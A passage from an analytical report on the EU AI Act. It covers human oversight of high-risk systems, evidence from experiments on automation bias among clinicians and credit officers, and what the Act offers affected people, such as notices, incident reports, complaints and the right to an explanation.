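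The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for an injured person. A tumour that the software missed in January may be discovered only the following year, when a hospital that kept its logs for just six months would already have deleted the record of what the software found. That hospital would have trouble showing that six months was an appropriate period for diagnostic software. Banks must keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law.

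### The weaker duty on AI literacy

Until Article 26 applies, the Act's only general rule on the competence of people using AI is Article 4, which has applied since February 2025 whether or not a system is high-risk. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and clarified that companies need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

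KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), an article from a German learning platform, calls the outcome a welcome, pragmatic adjustment because the duty survived. The old wording was already lenient, but it tied the measures to a result, so an authority could ask whether a bank's staff knew enough. Under the new wording, a bank can argue that it has complied by offering an online course, even if its credit officers learned little.

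Article 26(2) is stricter than Article 4 because it requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system have the necessary competence. The change to Article 4 therefore matters most before the high-risk duties begin. After that, it will still matter for systems that are not high-risk and for older systems that the transitional rules exempt.

### Approving, watching and overseeing

"Human in the loop" can mean almost any human involvement in an AI system. Baum and Laux propose a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if the system produces decisions by default but the person can prevent or change them.

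Suppose the bank's software drafts refusal letters. In one version, a letter goes out only after a credit officer approves it. In another, it goes out at six o'clock unless the officer stops it. If the officer is ill, the applicant receives nothing in the first version and a refusal in the second. A long-established scale of automation puts these versions at neighbouring levels, five and six, although the officer's role is quite different in each.

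A person in either position does not necessarily oversee the system. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system consciously and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. An officer who approves every letter without reading it is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. Nor is an operator who watches the pipeline pressure on a screen but cannot change it. A trained engineer who watches, can intervene and rightly leaves the system alone does oversee it, because that engineer would have stopped a dangerous output.

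On this account, the decision never depends on a person acting as overseer. This fits the gas company better than the bank or the hospital. Article 14(4) specifically mentions systems that give recommendations for people to decide on, so the legislators evidently expected the decision-maker to also be the overseer. Baum and Laux, who do not set out to interpret the Act's terms, accept that one person can hold both roles but warn that this reduces critical distance. Someone who only supervises can lose that distance too. Their example is a clinician who has worked with an intensive-care warning system for so long that the clinician has adopted its criteria for which patients are in danger.

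One proposal is to add a layer of oversight by someone who examines patterns across many decisions. A bank has good reason to do this if its software flags creditworthy recent immigrants three times as often as other good borrowers. An officer who handles one application at a time cannot tell that this is happening, but a colleague who compares refusal rates between groups could at least notice that something needs investigating.

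Human intervention under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, differs from oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person consented, that person can demand human intervention and contest the result. This right belongs to the person the decision is about, whereas oversight under Article 14 must be possible whether or not anyone complains and also serves bystanders who are not the subject of any decision.

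Baum and Laux argue that the test under Article 22 of the GDPR, as worded, is whether a human took part in the decision, while the test under Article 14 of the AI Act is whether the human could oversee the system effectively. Good monitoring could therefore protect people better than a formal approval step. In practice the difference is smaller, because data protection authorities require more than a token gesture and expect the human to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice also held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so a human signature at the bank does not necessarily take the case outside Article 22.

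### Thirty seconds per file

Suppose a bank's software flags 13,500 of 100,000 loan applicants, and a credit officer reviews every flagged file and may override any flag. At 30 seconds per file, the review takes 112.5 hours, or three weeks of one person's work. At ten minutes per file, it takes 2,250 hours, or sixty weeks, so the bank saves more than a year of salary by choosing the faster review.

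The provider may have done everything Article 14 requires. The software displays the reasons for each score, the instructions warn of automation bias, and the override button works. It is harder to decide whether the bank complies with Article 26, because the article does not mention time. The best textual argument against the bank is that overseers must have the "necessary support", and an officer without time to read the file lacks it. The bank would reply that the Act leaves it free to organise its own resources.

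The objection is the stronger argument if checking the score takes longer than 30 seconds, which depends on the task. In that time, the officer can notice that the software has attached the wrong person's payslip, but can't judge whether a short credit history has a harmless explanation. The officer is a gate but probably not an overseer by Baum and Laux's definition, because nobody in that position could substantially reduce the risk.

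The provider could specify a minimum review time among the oversight measures in its instructions, and the bank would then have to follow it. But the provider has little commercial reason to do so if a competitor's instructions do not set one.

### Systems too fast to interrupt

An automatic emergency brake acts before a driver can approve or veto the braking. Baum and Laux use this example to introduce "anticipatory oversight", in which people set limits before the system acts and revise them based on experience. Examples are the system's sensitivity and the distance at which it brakes. Limits that nobody can revise later are part of the design rather than a form of oversight.

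Most of the Act does not apply to cars, but the gas company could face the same problem if its controller changes the pressure within a fraction of a second. An engineer could set a maximum pressure that the software cannot exceed, and review the logs every week for signs that it is misreading a sensor. An injury could happen before the next review, so the passer-by's safety would depend mainly on the limit.

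Article 14(1) requires effective oversight of high-risk AI systems "during the period in which they are in use". It is debatable whether setting and revising a system's limits is enough. On a strict reading, someone must be able to intervene while a danger is developing, so a provider could not lawfully market a system that acts too fast for anyone to do so. On a more lenient reading, the period of use is the system's whole working life, so setting and revising its limits counts as oversight.

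The lenient reading is more convincing because the Act lists safety components of gas and electricity networks as permitted high-risk uses, and their purpose is often fast automatic control. Recital 73 also mentions built-in constraints that the system cannot override. But a provider that relies on such constraints must show that they work without human help, and the engineer must still be able to bring the system to a safe halt when a fault develops slowly.

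### A nominal reviewer does not change the classification

Under the European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer and presenting its software as mere assistance. Formal adoption was due to follow a consultation that ran until 23 July 2026, but as of December 2026 the text is still a draft.

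Under the draft section on Annex III, only a system's intended purpose determines whether it falls within a listed use, and human involvement cannot change that purpose. Even a reviewer with full power to overturn every output does not take the system out of the listed use. The European Commission treats oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so it cannot also be a reason to exempt them. Bauer paraphrases the draft more narrowly, as denying the exemption where the reviewer cannot in fact overturn the output.

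Human involvement can still help a provider show that one of the four exceptions in Article 6(3) applies, for example because the software only prepares an assessment. The Commission wants these exceptions read narrowly. Software that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions may count as preparatory, but software that recommends a decision in the particular case does not, even though the officer decides. Scoring or ranking applications does not qualify as a narrow procedural task, which is another of the exceptions.

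The exception for software that detects departures from earlier decisions requires "proper human review". In the draft, this means a meaningful and comprehensive review that considers the software's result together with everything that went into the original assessment. An officer with 30 seconds per file could hardly do that. The software must also provide information about the discrepancy, not just flag it. These requirements apply only to this exception, not to Article 14, but until the Commission issues guidelines on Article 14, they usefully indicate what it regards as real review.

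### Spain's advice to approve every action

In a non-binding guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many (AESIA, 2025). In its two examples, a doctor checks every insulin dose that a smart pump proposes, and an official checks every amount of financial aid proposed for a family. The agency advises against letting a system act and having people reverse its mistakes later, because harm to fundamental rights can be hard to undo. It intends to update the guide after the Digital Omnibus.

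This is stricter than Article 14, which requires human confirmation of individual outputs only for remote biometric identification. It suits loans and insulin doses, where a short delay does little harm, but it cannot work for a pressure controller that has to react immediately. The agency also uses "on the loop" only for correction after the event, so its advice does not address the case of an engineer who watches a system and can stop an output before it takes effect.

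Requiring approval of every action also encourages the 30-second review, since a busy office will look for ways to approve faster. AESIA recommends that the system record both what it proposed and what the person finally decided, which would expose this. If the bank knows that roughly 70% of its flags are wrong, and finds from these records that its officers override only 1% of flags, it can tell that they leave most of the errors uncorrected.

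The other measure is a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce some wrong outputs to test the people overseeing it. For example, the system might recommend an unsuitable insulin dose to a doctor based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor would have to spot the mistake and enter the correct dose. AESIA limits the mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could injure a patient. Staff who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual, so the results are likely to overstate how well they catch errors in daily work.

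## How well human overseers catch model errors

Human oversight protects third parties only if overseers catch more errors than they add. In experiments, people catch many of a system's mistakes, but a wrong output also leads them to make mistakes they would not have made alone.

Automation bias can cause omission errors and commission errors, according to the standard definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring. A radiologist makes an omission error by overlooking a tumour because the software found nothing, while a credit officer makes a commission error by refusing a good borrower because the software flagged them.

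### Errors caught and errors added

Suppose a system handles N cases and gives a wrong output in a share e of them. The overseer catches a share d of the wrong outputs, but also wrongly reverses a share r of the correct ones. Then:

Errors reaching third parties = N × e × (1 − d) + N × (1 − e) × r

With 10,000 cases and an error rate of 5%, the system makes 500 errors. An overseer who catches 40% of them misses 300. If the overseer also wrongly reverses 1% of the 9,500 correct outputs, that adds 95 errors, for a total of 395 instead of 500.

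If the provider improves the system until it errs in only 1% of cases, and the overseer stays the same, the system makes 100 errors. The overseer catches 40 of them but adds 99, which leaves 159 errors instead of 100, so the third parties would be better off without the overseer.

Oversight reduces the number of errors only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × r, where e is the system's error rate, d is the share of wrong outputs the overseer corrects, and r is the share of correct outputs the overseer reverses. For this overseer, the system must err in more than about 2.4% of cases. Both d and r will change as a system improves. People who rarely see it fail may stop reversing correct outputs, but they may also stop looking for wrong ones. Bauer argues that people become less able to oversee a system precisely when it is good.

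The formula gives all errors equal weight, although a missed tumour is far worse than an unnecessary second scan. It also leaves out who is harmed by each error. The bank's system flagged 9,500 good borrowers and 4,000 future defaulters. A credit officer who catches 40% of the wrong flags saves 3,800 applicants from refusal, leaving 5,700 refused. If the officer also wrongly clears 1% of the correct flags, the bank makes 40 bad loans. An officer who overrides too readily therefore benefits applicants at the bank's expense.

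### Early doubts about human review

In 2022, Ben Green reviewed policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), he objected that these policies rely on people to oversee algorithms effectively, without evidence that they can. He feared that the policies would legitimise flawed algorithms and let agencies escape accountability for the resulting harm.

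Wilson and colleagues also describe a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. It found that, on average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance in decision tasks and improved it in creative ones. It also reduced performance where the AI alone was better than the person, and improved it where the AI was not better.

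It is demanding to compare a human working with an AI system against the better of the two working alone. A radiologist with software can outperform a radiologist without it and still do worse than the software alone. This combination benefits patients whose hospital would otherwise have no software. But Article 14 expects the overseer to reduce the system's risks, so the relevant comparison here is with the software alone.

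Overseers can do worse than the model alone if they disregard its good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a large language model and some without. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had no access to it. Part of the gap may come from how the physicians questioned the model, but they clearly left much of its ability unused.

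### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

Both d and r can be estimated from a randomised experiment on diagnosing torn knee ligaments that Bauer cites against Article 14. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each read 200 MRI scans twice, once with AI software and once without, with a two-week break between. Beforehand, the researchers told them how accurate the software was, showed them examples of its mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely. The screen also showed how confident the software was in each diagnosis.

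With the software, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, but they still made 290 errors in 8,000 readings. In 132 cases (45.5% of the errors and 1.7% of all readings), the clinician had been right without the software and went wrong when it gave a wrong diagnosis. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias.

The software was wrong in 9.1% of readings. The clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in 67% of those readings, and they were wrong in about 0.7% of the readings where the software was right. The table shows the formula applied to these results, alongside the two invented examples.

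| Per 10,000 cases | e | d | r | Errors without overseer | Errors with overseer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented example | 5% | 40% | 1% | 500 | 395 |
| Same overseer, better system | 1% | 40% | 1% | 100 | 159 |
| Knee scans | 9.1% | 67% | 0.7% | 910 | about 360 |

The clinicians alone would have made about 1,280 errors per 10,000 readings, so the clinicians and software together did much better than either alone. This is good evidence that oversight can work.

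The clinicians could have caught more of the software's errors. When they read the same scans without the software, they were right in 77% of the cases it got wrong. Seeing the wrong diagnosis lowered their accuracy in these cases by ten percentage points. The 45.5% figure probably overstates the effect, because people who read a scan twice sometimes change their minds anyway. In 0.8% of readings, clinicians were wrong without the software but right when it showed them a wrong diagnosis.

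Bauer argues that Article 14(4)(b), the provision on automation bias, failed here in a way that it "anticipates and cannot prevent". The clinicians' failure to recognise their own bias supports him. The researchers interviewed 20 of them afterwards, and all denied that the software had misled them. But the warnings may have prevented other errors. The experiment cannot show whether they did, because every clinician received the warnings.

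The least specialised clinicians were the most easily misled, but they also improved the most, from 79.0% to 95.5%. The study took place in a laboratory and covered a single type of injury, and the clinicians were not responsible for real patients. Two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company.

### Mammograms with planted mistakes

Overseers did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard categories. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

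| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when suggestion was right | Rated correctly when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists caught only one in five of the model's wrong suggestions and departed from about a fifth of its correct ones. If the second rate held throughout the last 40 mammograms, they misrated about 15. They would have misrated 12 if they had copied every suggestion. Very experienced radiologists were about as accurate as the suggestions alone.

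The experiment shows that qualified people can abandon correct judgements in large numbers after a short run of good advice, but its figures do not carry over directly to hospitals. A product that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases would be unusually bad, and not every wrong category is a missed cancer. The radiologists may also have found it harder to defend their own view than the knee clinicians did, because neighbouring categories differ less clearly than torn and intact ligaments.

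*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide accurately, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without help.

### Hiring and lending decisions

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested people in the position of the bank's credit officer. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had performed well.

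One group decided without AI. Another received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third received them from a "generic" AI that considered both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make them more cautious. They followed the generic AI as often as the other group followed the fair one. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women, but those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender difference but not the nationality difference.

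Yet even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow machine advice, rather than automation bias. Participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, and most would have earned more by following either system.

Frequent overrides are therefore weak evidence of good oversight. If a bank's officers reverse many flags but choose which ones based on their own prejudices, this does little to help applicants who were wrongly refused. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the experiment for the Commission, concludes that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

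The experiment supports that conclusion for discrimination, but it does not measure how many wrong outputs people catch. A recommendation based partly on gender can still identify the better performer, and the generic models were more accurate than the fair ones on the data used to build them. The stakes were only a few euros per person. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out, which a bank cannot give for loans it refused.

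### What helps overseers

Warnings work better when they concern the specific case. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

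The trial does not separate the effect of the traffic light from the effect of the general accuracy figure. The light averaged the ratings of three other language models, so it could show green for a mistake all three share. Still, the comparison group also had AI training, so the result is a gain over training alone.

Explanations have a poorer record of helping people catch errors. In a 2023 trial led by Sarah Jabbour, systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by over 11 percentage points. When the AI explained those predictions, accuracy still fell by about nine points (AuntMinnie, *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*). With a standard model, predictions and explanations together raised accuracy by more than four points. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites newer evidence that explanations do not consistently reduce automation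 bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong outputs. A hospital should therefore not assume that its radiologists will catch more errors because the software highlights part of a scan.

Another remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the output. The knee experiment suggests what this could achieve. In about 18% of readings, either the software or the clinician working alone was wrong, but not both. Both were wrong in 2.1%. If a third reader settled every disagreement correctly, at most 2.1% of diagnoses would still be wrong, compared with 3.6% when clinicians saw the software's answer from the start. In practice, third readers also make mistakes, and the hospital would have to pay for a third reading of almost a fifth of the scans.

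Researchers have also tested "cognitive forcing", interface designs that make people think before accepting an output. However, *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that the reviews it covered mostly recommend remedies without pooling evidence on whether they work.

Overseers also need time to check. *Check the box!*, a study of software that preselects job applicants, found that how intensively people checked affected the quality of their decisions. People also defer more to software when its output is harder to verify. These findings suggest that a credit officer's 30-second review may be too short, although neither establishes a minimum review time. Faster work is not necessarily careless, however. In the knee experiment, average reading time fell from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds with the software, while accuracy rose.

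The mammogram experiment suggests that professional experience helps. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, also found that more advanced radiology training had a strong protective effect, but the sample was small and the study used written descriptions instead of images. It is less clear whether training people on a system's known mistakes helps. The knee clinicians had seen examples of such mistakes and were still misled, but the experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced their errors.

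The software can also withhold outputs that are likely to mislead. The knee researchers estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis for 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented 41.7% of the errors they attributed to automation bias. Total errors would have fallen by only 8.6%, because clinicians also make mistakes on their own. A later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that withholding outputs helps when the person is better than the AI, but showing them all is preferable when the AI is better.

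### Whether a duty to raise awareness can reduce the bias

Article 14(4)(b) requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to tell overseers about the bias, which a paragraph in the instructions would satisfy.

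Some argue that Article 14 requires providers to take measures that make automation bias less likely, not just to make overseers aware of it. They reason that the article requires oversight to be effective, and awareness that changes nothing does not make it effective. The counterargument is that the provision mentions awareness rather than results, and only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

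The experiments support Laux and Ruschemeier's position. The clinicians in the knee study and the professionals using the generic AI had received the kind of warning a paragraph in the instructions would contain, but wrong or biased outputs still influenced them. The word "remain" also suggests a measure that continues during use, such as a warning attached to a doubtful case.

Many causes of the bias lie outside the provider's control, however. The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many files an officer handles, which affects how tired the officer is. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the "competence, training and authority" and "necessary support" it requires should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must address the causes they control. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on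 medical responsibility, similarly concludes from the two articles that a clinician needs knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge an output. This reading is persuasive because otherwise nobody would be responsible for the workload.

Proving a breach would be difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that automation bias could itself be evidence that a provider or deployer failed to raise awareness of it effectively. That goes too far if they mean that any occurrence is enough, because even well-warned clinicians sometimes follow a wrong output. They concede that a single decision will rarely demonstrate the bias. A radiologist who misses the same tumour as the software may have trusted it too much or may have misread the scan. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the information given to overseers and the time stamps of their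 decisions.

Sometimes the correct decision is unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of recruitment software whose provider treats selection as fair if each group's rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the provider's measure. But an overseer may reasonably decide that a difference of one person proves nothing, and EU discrimination law does not depend on the provider's threshold. A court would then struggle to decide whether the overseer had relied too much on the software.

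Laux and Ruschemeier also warn of overcorrection. Because Article 14 names only the tendency to trust a system too much, providers have an incentive to design systems that encourage distrust. In the invented example with 500 errors, suppose such a design raises the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%, but also the share of correct outputs wrongly reversed from 1% to 3%. The total number of wrong decisions affecting third parties then rises from 395 to 485, even though the overseer catches more of the system's errors.

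They propose that the technical standards refer to current research on automation bias, which would oblige providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with it. The most rigorous version would be to test each oversight arrangement in practice, but they expect little enthusiasm for the cost and offer a checklist as an alternative. A checklist would be cheaper, but it could not show whether a hospital's radiologists catch two-thirds of the software's mistakes or one-fifth. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, took a stricter position while the Act was still a proposal, arguing that nobody should rely on oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse.

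## What the Act gives people affected by a high-risk system

The AI Act entitles some people to be told that an organisation is using a high-risk system on them and to have certain decisions explained. It also lets anyone complain to an authority. Its other provisions on affected people require information to go to public bodies rather than to the people themselves. The table shows what each provision offers in the three invented cases once the high-risk duties apply.

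| Provision | What it does | Loan applicant | Patient | Passer-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 26(7) | Employer informs workers | No | No | No |
| Article 26(11) | Deployer informs people about whom it decides | Yes | No | No |
| Article 27 | Deployer assesses effects on fundamental rights | Yes, but the results go to an authority | No | No |
| Article 73 | Provider reports serious incidents to an authority | Only if the refusal broke fundamental rights law | Device law covers the injury instead | Yes |
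| Article 77 | Fundamental rights bodies obtain documents | Yes | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Article 85 | Anyone can complain to an authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Article 86 | Deployer explains a decision | Yes, unless other EU law already provides for it | Probably not | No |

### Notice to workers and decision subjects

Article 26(7) requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator, counts recruitment software among the systems covered. A works council may therefore hear about such software even though the applicants it sorts do not work for the company yet. Article 26(7) gives nobody a veto, but Article 2(11), reproduced by Osborne Clarke, allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better.

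Job applicants and loan applicants have to rely on Article 26(11). It requires a deployer that uses an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, to tell those people that they are subject to its use. The bank must therefore tell loan applicants about its scoring software even if a credit officer makes every decision, and even if the bank grants the loan. The hospital does not have to tell the patient, because its software is high-risk under product law rather than Annex III. The passer-by gets no notice either, because a pressure controller makes no decisions about people.

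The paragraph does not specify when or how the bank must give notice, so the bank may try to meet the duty with a line in its loan terms. Recital 93, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, recommends stating the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. It does not recommend stating how often the system is wrong, so an applicant can receive a notice that follows the recital without learning that most of the people the system flags would have repaid. The notice is still useful, because people who don't know about the system will not ask the bank to explain what it did.

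### Assessing the impact on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies and private companies that provide public services when they use Annex III systems. It also applies to any organisation that uses AI to rate borrowers or to price life or health insurance, so the bank must carry out an assessment. The gas company is exempt because the article excludes critical infrastructure, and the hospital is exempt because the article covers only Annex III systems.

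The bank has to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, what specific harm they could suffer and how people will oversee the system. It must also plan what it will do if that harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. In doing so, it has to take the provider's instructions into account. If those instructions omit accuracy figures for specific groups, the bank may not know that the software wrongly flags recent immigrants far more often than others, and its assessment may miss the most serious risk.

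The bank sends the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority. Public authorities must also publish a summary in the EU database, but a private bank does not have to. Applicants have no right to read the assessment.

The Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, made it easier to combine the exercise with the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR often requires. The bank may now refer to the relevant parts of that document or copy them, and the AI Office must provide a questionnaire that allows this. The change should not reduce protection, because it applies only where the earlier document already meets the obligation. The bank would still have to do most of the work if its data protection assessment covered hacking and storage periods but ignored discrimination.

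### Incident reports go to authorities

Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The term covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The reporting deadline ranges from two to fifteen days, depending on the incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

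The provider of the gas company's system would have to report the passer-by's injury within 15 days of either company becoming aware of the incident. The limit would be ten days if the passer-by died, and two days if the explosion also seriously and irreversibly disrupted the gas network. In each case, the provider would have to report sooner if it established before the deadline that the system probably caused the harm.

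A wrongly refused loan is a serious incident only if the refusal breaches fundamental rights law, for instance because the software discriminates by ethnic origin. For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of this kind, so a missed tumour does not have to be reported under the AI Act. The manufacturer may instead have to report the patient's injury under the EU's device rules.

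The Act gives victims no right to a copy of these reports, and authorities must protect the trade secrets in them. Article 73 can still indirectly help an injured person prove what happened. The provider must investigate the incident, and until it has informed the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The Digital Omnibus changed who receives reports about systems that the AI Office supervises exclusively, such as many of those built on a general-purpose model from the same company. Their providers report to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the provider's home country. If an Irish company's recruitment software of this kind discriminates against applicants in Spain, the new Article 75(1a) ensures that the Irish authority is informed but does not mention the Spanish one.

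The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, a date set before the legislators postponed the high-risk rules.

### Complaints

Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act. They do not need to have suffered harm themselves. Consumer organisations can also complain, and since 27 July 2026 they have been able to bring collective actions under the Act, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

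An authority that receives a complaint must take it into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures, but the Act does not require it to investigate the individual case or report back to the complainant. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority must tell the complainant about the progress and outcome of the complaint, and a complainant who hears nothing for three months can go to court.

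A complainant also has to suspect an infringement, so the patient needs some reason beyond the missed tumour to think that the provider or the hospital broke the rules. In some countries, it may be unclear where to send the complaint. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states have yet to appoint authorities to supervise certain AI systems. The AI Office may use its investigative powers in response to a complaint about a system it supervises.

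### Help from equality bodies and data protection authorities

An applicant who suspects discrimination may do better to approach a body that enforces fundamental rights, such as a national equality body. Article 77 lets these bodies obtain information and documents held under the Act if they need them for their work. They could request the technical documentation, in which the provider may have recorded how the software treats recent immigrants.

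Before the Digital Omnibus, Article 77 let equality bodies request a high-risk system's documentation themselves, and they only had to inform the market surveillance authority. They now have to ask that authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer where necessary and hand them over without undue delay. This adds a step and could block access under the Act altogether in a country without a functioning authority. But recital 36 of the Digital Omnibus confirms that equality bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly.

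The amendment may also have widened the right, because the old text applied only to Annex III systems and the new one drops that limit. An equality body could therefore argue that it is entitled to see the file on diagnostic software that works less well on dark skin.

If the documents do not show whether there was a breach, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. Comparing thousands of applicants in a test could reveal a difference in treatment that no explanation of a single refusal would show. The applicant can suggest a test but has no right to one.

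### The right to an explanation

Article 86 is the only provision of the Act that entitles a third party to reasons. The text in the European Commission's *Article 86* sets four conditions:

- the system is a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure;
- the deployer took a decision on the basis of its output;
- the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them similarly significantly;
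- the person considers that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The refused loan applicant should meet all four conditions. The phrase about similarly significant effects comes from the GDPR, whose recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The last condition depends on what the applicant considers harmful, so the bank cannot demand proof of harm before it answers.

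The second condition leaves more room for dispute. Recital 171, also in Mishcon de Reya's copy, describes decisions based "mainly" on the output, a word the article does not use. A bank could argue that the score was not the main reason for a refusal because its officers also weigh income, savings and a conversation with the customer. But recitals cannot narrow the article's wording, and the better reading is that it is enough for the output to have contributed materially to the refusal.

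A provider can also take a system outside Article 86 by concluding that it qualifies for an exception in Article 6(3). AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an essay from a Dutch research programme, warns that companies may use the exceptions for systems that ought to count as high-risk. The exceptions do not apply to credit scoring, because it involves profiling, but someone affected by a tool that only sorts benefit claims by type might receive no explanation.

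If the conditions are met, the deployer must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The bank might tell the applicant that the software flagged the application because their credit history was only 14 months long, that an officer reviewed the flag and could have overridden it, and that the size of the loan also counted against them.

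Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a report for Austria's social affairs ministry, point out that the Act gives companies no detailed instructions on what to include in an explanation. When they wrote, there was no case law, although a first case, *Yettel Bulgaria*, was pending at the EU's Court of Justice. Article 86 also sets no deadline. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, asks for guidelines under which deployers would explain significant decisions without being asked and would have to give prompt reasons for refusing a request.

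BEUC also wants the explanation to give consumers enough information to recognise a breach of the Act, such as biased data or missing oversight, and complain under Article 85. This has some support in recital 171, under which the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. But Article 86 covers the system's role and the elements of the decision, and the quality of the training data is hard to fit into either. Oversight fits better, because a bank can hardly describe the software's role honestly without stating whether anyone checked its result.

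Article 86 requires the bank only to explain its decision. The applicant cannot use the article to have the refusal reviewed, correct a mistake or claim compensation. If the bank confused them with someone else, they have to turn to data protection law, discrimination law or the law of damages.

Enforcement is also uncertain. Article 99(4), which sets the maximum fines for the main high-risk duties, does not list Article 86 or Article 27. Member states must still set penalties, but the fine for a bank that ignores requests for explanations might vary widely between countries.

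### Does Article 86 apply yet?

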